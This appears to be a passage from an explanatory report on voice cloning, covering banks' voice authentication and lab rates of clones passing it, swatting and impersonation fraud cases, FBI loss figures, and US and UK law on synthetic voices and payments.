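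Lloyds had not dropped Voice ID by November 2026 either. In *Voice ID*, Lloyds Bank still assures customers that only they can access their account information by voice. It advises people who speak through a synthesiser not to enrol, because some synthesisers share the same voice, but it does not warn customers about voice clones.

In Australia, the tax office was still enrolling callers in January 2026, according to a privacy notice from the Australian Taxation Office (2026).

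Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service has also defended voice authentication, in decision *DRN-5929733*. A customer of first direct, a brand of HSBC UK, complained that its Voice ID struggled with regional accents. The ombudsman rejected his complaint in a decision that he had until 10 February 2026 to accept. She found it reasonable for the bank to rely on Voice ID, which she wrote "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". The complaint was not about cloning, so she had no reason to examine the point closely. But her statement is wrong, because a twin had got past the same bank's voice check in 2017 by imitating his sibling.

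Some of the largest suppliers of voice authentication have been less committed to it than the banks. Amazon stopped taking new customers for its service in May 2025 and said support would end on 20 May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025). Google removed its equivalent from its website two months after Amazon's announcement. Mitchell (2025) reported in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* that Microsoft's interest was fading, although it had bought Nuance in 2022, when Nuance held 80% to 90% of the market.

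Voice clones were only part of the reason the three companies stopped selling voice authentication, which was also a marginal product for all of them. Matt Smallman, a consultant whom Mitchell interviewed, said that Amazon and Google had never offered the synthetic speech detection that top banks needed, and that the growing risk to their reputations made it easier to leave. Specialist firms such as Pindrop have continued to sell voice authentication.

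### How often clones pass

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that accepting a voiceprint as proof of identity was "a crazy thing to still be doing". He said AI had "fully defeated" it, according to Fortune (2025).

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have since measured the problem in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They trained three free voice-cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, then tested the clones against a speaker verification model set to accept only one stranger in 10,000, the rate in the tightened US draft guidance.

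| Cloning system | Type | Share of clones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Text-to-speech | 82.7% |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text-to-speech | 56.2% |
| RVC | Voice conversion | 43.1% |

A check that almost never mistakes one person for another accepted four to eight of every ten voice clones. The clones' average similarity to the real speaker ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, while two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. Because these ranges overlap so much, a stricter threshold would soon reject real customers.

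Even the least successful system, at 43.1%, would get through about 82% of the time if given three independent tries. The true figure is probably lower, because some voices are easier to clone than others and a clone that has failed once is more likely to fail again.

These are laboratory results. Hong and colleagues describe the systems at risk as commercial, but the model they tested is a published design that they trained themselves. They also had four times as much speech from each person as Cox used. Nobody has published a comparable rate for a live bank.

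Banks can add a second program that looks for signs of synthetic speech. The best detector that Hong and colleagues tried had an error rate of 0.83% on clones from the three systems it had trained on, but 24.84% on speech from eight unfamiliar systems. The second rate was measured at the setting where the detector makes both kinds of mistake equally often, so it would accept about one fake in four and reject about one real speaker in four, which is too many for a bank's phone line. Noise raised the error rate on familiar clones to 16.24%, although training on noisy audio brought it back down to 2.55%.

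Goldstein and Sattar (2026) report in *The voice fraud threat to banking* that detectors which do well in the laboratory commonly lose accuracy on ordinary phone calls, which are often noisy. They work for a company that sells fraud detection, so they have an interest in the threat looking large. They write that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, but give no source. They concede that many institutions still see this kind of fraud as an emerging threat.

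They advise combining the voice with the caller's behaviour and the details of the transaction. Some companies already ask for more than a voice in certain cases. Chase's staff may ask callers security questions, depending on the request, and Schwab warns on its page that riskier transactions may need a PIN. Cox reached his transactions with a cloned voice and a date of birth, but how much a clone can do at a bank with extra checks depends on which requests trigger them.

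## Fake voices in phone threats and scams, and the law on them

In February 2023 a caller using a synthetic voice that sounded like a panicked man told police in Dubuque, Iowa, that he had put explosives in Hempstead High School. The school locked down, and officers searched it and found nothing. Cox reported in April that the call was part of a long campaign by one swatter, known on Telegram as Torswats, who took paid orders. Nothing in Cox's report suggests that the voice imitated a real person.

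### Torswats

Torswats had posted at least 35 recordings of calls. Cox wrote in Vice that all but two appeared to use a synthetic voice, usually the same male one. He linked the recordings to real incidents by comparing them with local news stories and the addresses given in the calls. The Dubuque police also confirmed to him that the voice in one Hempstead call was "automated or synthesized". For most of the other calls, the evidence of a synthetic voice is how it sounded and how little it varied from call to call.

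Nobody identified the tool, and Cox left open whether it used AI. *Incident 524* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, also lists the tool as unknown. But it includes "deepfake technology" among the systems involved, which is a stronger claim than Cox made in his article, the only report the entry cites.

Federal prosecutors later charged Alan Filion, a Californian who was 16 when the article came out. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion* (2024) lists "Torswats" as one of his aliases. He pleaded guilty to making four threatening calls, and in February 2025 a judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. According to the Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*, he made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between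 August 2022 and January 2024. The plea supports the upper end of Cox's estimate of "dozens, and potentially hundreds". The department's announcement does not mention synthetic voices, and making the threats in his own voice would have been the same crime.

Cox's article was the first to connect Torswats publicly with these incidents, but it probably did not lead investigators to him. The FBI had begun to monitor channels linked to him after threats to a school in Washington State in October 2022, according to court records described in the Wired story *YouTube, Discord, and Lord of the Rings Led Police to a Teen*. After Cox's article appeared, Torswats deleted the recordings and announced a break of at least a month, but he did not stop for long. Three of the four calls that Filion admitted making date from May and July 2023.

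### Two investigations that are mainly about faces

Cox's two later reports on live scams are mainly about faces, though they are often cited in discussions of voice cloning. He confirmed on the 404 Media podcast episode *Meta's AI Chat Bots Are a Disaster* that he wrote *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here*, an April 2025 article about deepfakes (AI fakes of a person's face or voice) in video calls. The article opens with a young Black man at a laptop who appears on Skype as an older white man with a beard and flatters an elderly woman.

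The article's subheading lists voice among the things that fraudsters can change during a call. But the opening example is a changed face, and Cox talked about faces on the podcast. His colleague Samantha Cole later described the investigation as covering scams that used both voice and video. This is reasonable evidence that some scammers change their voices on video calls, but it doesn't show how often they do or how good the results are.

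The videos came from a fraud-focused Telegram channel, so they probably show the calls that went well. Cox said on a podcast that he had earlier looked at tools sold for beating identity checks and suspected that some were scams. A Nigerian scammer called Format Boy told him that live face-swapping was not yet good enough to pass such checks. But a researcher who follows fraud groups showed him a video of a fake passing an identity check at the payment service Cash App.

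For the Haotian AI story of May 2026, Cox obtained the software and saw it work, rather than relying on sellers' claims or clips. The extract in beSpacific says this was the first time a journalist had tested the program. 404 Media also found that Haotian AI had earned its makers more than $4 million from customers, though that figure doesn't measure how much the customers' victims lost. 404 Media linked the program to money-laundering networks and to the businesses that serve scam compounds in South East Asia. The program was probably based on open-source face-swapping tools, so customers were mostly paying for technical support.

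404 Media's *The Chinese Deepfake Software Powering Scams* calls the program "realtime video deepfake software", and the test Cox describes is of a face, so the article is not evidence about cloned voices. It does help show when a scammer needs a cloned voice. The target of a romance scam has never heard the man in the photographs speak, so any plausible voice will do. Someone who poses as a target's daughter or boss also has to sound like that person, and a face-swapping program can't help with that.

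### What the fraud figures count

Official figures on cloned voices are limited. In April 2026 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center published losses from AI-related fraud for the first time. The totals in the table come from SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) and the breakdown from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

| Reported to the FBI for 2025 | Complaints | Losses |
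|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | more than 1 million | $20.9 billion |
| AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893 million |
| AI-assisted investment scams | – | $632 million |
| Cloned voices of relatives in distress | – | more than $5 million |

AI-related complaints were about 2% of the total and accounted for about 4% of the losses. The scam that dominates news coverage of voice cloning, a call that seems to come from a terrified relative, made up less than 1% of the AI-related losses. That figure doesn't include all losses from voice cloning, since a scam imitating a company's chief executive would be counted in another category. The FBI's main categories describe the type of scam, not the technology used. Its IC3 brochure lists $3 billion in losses from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers to get a payment.

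The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also collects fraud complaints, put losses to investment scams at $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. That figure doesn't separate out scams that used fake voices either. AARP adds that older adults accounted for $352 million of the FBI's total for AI-related losses.

SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", and the FBI has said the figure may be too low. Many victims never report a fraud, and some don't realise that a voice was fake. But the AI total depends on complaints that mention AI, so it can also include cases where people wrongly suspected it. Missed cases probably outnumber these mistaken ones.

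Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimated from a survey that scammers took about $68 billion from 15 million American adults in 2025, more than three times the losses reported to the FBI for all internet crime, which suggests that much of the loss goes unreported. Arshad (2026) reported in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* that 12% of the scams in the survey involved AI or a deepfake. The people surveyed were no better able to check whether AI was used than the people who complained to the FBI, so the survey is better evidence of unreported fraud than of the share that used AI.

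### How anyone knows that a voice was cloned

The best proof that a caller used a cloned voice is a recording that experts can test, or records that tie a suspect to the software. Most phone calls leave neither, so police write down what the victim remembers of the voice, and journalists then write headlines that present the use of AI as fact.

Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, answered a call in May from a man who said a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He played a voice that cried, apologised and said "I love you, mom". She followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, while her daughter was at work. Del Mastro was sure she had heard her daughter, and the voice may well have been a clone. But Arshad cites no recording or forensic test, and it is hard to recognise a voice from a few seconds of sobbing.

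Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people become less wary when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. This helps explain why clones work, and it means a stranger with a similar voice might also succeed, particularly with a frightened parent.

Suppose scammers make 1,000 fake kidnapping calls, using a voice clone in 100 and an actor in the other 900. If clones convince half of the parents that they are hearing their child, and actors convince one in ten, then clones would convince 50 parents and actors would convince 90. Most of the convinced parents would have heard an actor.

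Police statements can have the same weakness. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*, reported in October 2026 that scammers in Osceola County, Florida, had left a resident a voicemail in the voice of Steve Moser and had also used his picture. She attributed the cloning claim to the police. Her article calls Moser the sheriff, but it also quotes Sheriff Chris Blackmon, and the web address of the News6 story she links to refers to a sheriff's captain. Lindsay (2026), in *AI scammers clone deputies' voices to demand money from Osceola County residents*, describes the person imitated as a real deputy. Cole's headline probably overstates his rank.

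An expert could at least test a voicemail, though neither report describes a test. Cole also mentions similar scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania. Reports of those scams described some callers as sounding like local officers but did not mention AI, so it would be premature to count these cases as voice cloning.

In November 2026, prosecutors announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, who allegedly used AI to imitate executives' voices, and sometimes their faces, in calls to employees. The alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and cost companies more than $129 million, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). The six losses listed in the article total about $32 million, including $11.6 million from a British financial technology company. All three defendants were awaiting extradition, and no court had tested the evidence.

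The scheme also shows that much of such a fraud can work without a cloned voice. It often began with an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, and the caller then sent the employee to a supposed lawyer at a major firm. Soall had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group used AI to imitate lawyers too, but a confident man with a script could have played the lawyer without it, because an employee who had never spoken to the lawyer would not know how he sounded.

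The best-established case involves N3on, a popular streamer. David Anthony Sanchez posed as N3on and as his representative to persuade the organisers of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke or a celebrity, that N3on would promote it. He set up accounts, signed agreements in N3on's name and sent an AI-generated recording of the streamer's voice to confirm the deal. The victims sent him about $260,000. Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, and received 47 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). Hawking reported in *Florida Man Jailed for Using AI to Impersonate Streamer in Memecoin Scam* (2026) that the court also ordered him to repay his victims.

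In this case, Sanchez sent the fake voice as a recording, so investigators did not have to rely on anyone's memory of a call. The department does not name the tool. It is also unclear how much the recording contributed, because the victims also had the accounts and the signed agreements.

In September 2026, N3on announced an endless stream by an AI version of himself, which makes such cases harder to judge by ear or by software. Even if software detects that a clip of him is synthetic, someone still has to check whether he approved it.

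### What the law covers

None of these prosecutions needed a law about AI. Prosecutors charged Filion under an ordinary statute on interstate threats. Sanchez admitted money laundering and identity theft, and prosecutors charged the three alleged executive impersonators with wire fraud as well. Impersonating a police officer is a felony in Florida whatever voice the caller uses. Courts can punish much voice fraud under existing criminal law once the police find the person responsible.

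US regulators have mostly extended older rules. In February 2024, soon after the fake Biden robocall, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. With some exceptions, callers need a person's prior consent to use such a voice in a robocall. Enforcers don't have to prove fraud, because a call can be illegal even if everything in it is true. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law.

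The FCC's ruling applies to callers and does not require the company that made the voice to check anything. Its application to a scammer who talks through live voice conversion is less clear, since a person is speaking. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that federal district courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. A judge in a private lawsuit could therefore decide that the FCC was wrong about AI voices, although its reading of the word "artificial" is a natural one.

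The FTC's impersonation rule took effect in April 2024. It bans posing as a business or a government body, and lets the FTC seek refunds for victims and civil penalties in federal court. The rule covers a caller who pretends to be from a sheriff's office but not one who pretends to be somebody's daughter, because it does not cover the impersonation of private individuals. When the FTC adopted the rule, it proposed adding individuals and making companies liable if they supply goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, a customer will use for illegal impersonation. Neither proposal had become a rule by the start of 2025.

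Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice against unauthorised use. It also allows lawsuits against anyone who offers a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. That would cover a service sold for impersonation, but ElevenLabs could argue that its main business is narration and dubbing. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025, took a similar approach to tools designed mainly to make unauthorised copies.

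A California law addresses the contracts that worried the voice actors Cox interviewed. Since January 2025, a clause that lets a client replace an actor's work with a digital copy has generally been unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the actor had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. The law helps actors whose clients want to obey it, but it doesn't address harassers.

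### Toolmakers, callers and payments

Those who want duties on toolmakers can point out that a company deals with its customers before they do any harm, while the police usually get involved afterwards, when the caller may be abroad or impossible to identify. A consent check at one large company can stop many people who would never build a cloning system themselves. Such a check is also a modest requirement, since Consumer Reports found in 2025 that two companies already did more than ask customers to tick a box.

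The first argument against such a law is that open models have no company to check their users. Haotian AI seems to have built a business on similar free tools. Its sellers would fail almost any test of what they knew about their customers, but an American court would struggle to reach them. The law would mainly burden the companies that already try to comply. A badly designed check could also exclude some of the people with the most to gain from a cloned voice, because somebody who has lost the ability to speak can't read a fresh script aloud to prove consent.

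Protecting payments works whether the voice is a clone, an actor's or the scammer's own. A company can require staff to ring an executive back on a known number before making a large transfer. A bank can delay an unusual payment and ask the customer about it. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims tricked into sending money within the UK, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, so both have a reason to stop fraudulent payments. US law generally offers much less protection to people who make the transfer themselves. Even the British rules would not have covered wires abroad like Del Mastro's.

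Payment controls look like the better place to start against fraud, because most of the losses in the FBI's figures have no known connection with AI and many of the scams would work without a cloned voice. But they would not help when someone fakes a politician's voice or makes an actor appear to shout slurs, because no payment is involved. Checking for the speaker's consent would help in those cases, at least against people who use commercial tools. It would not have stopped Torswats, whose synthetic voice may not have been cloned from a real person. A toolmaker could have caught his calls only by screening the words or tracing the account, and no one ever established which tool he used.
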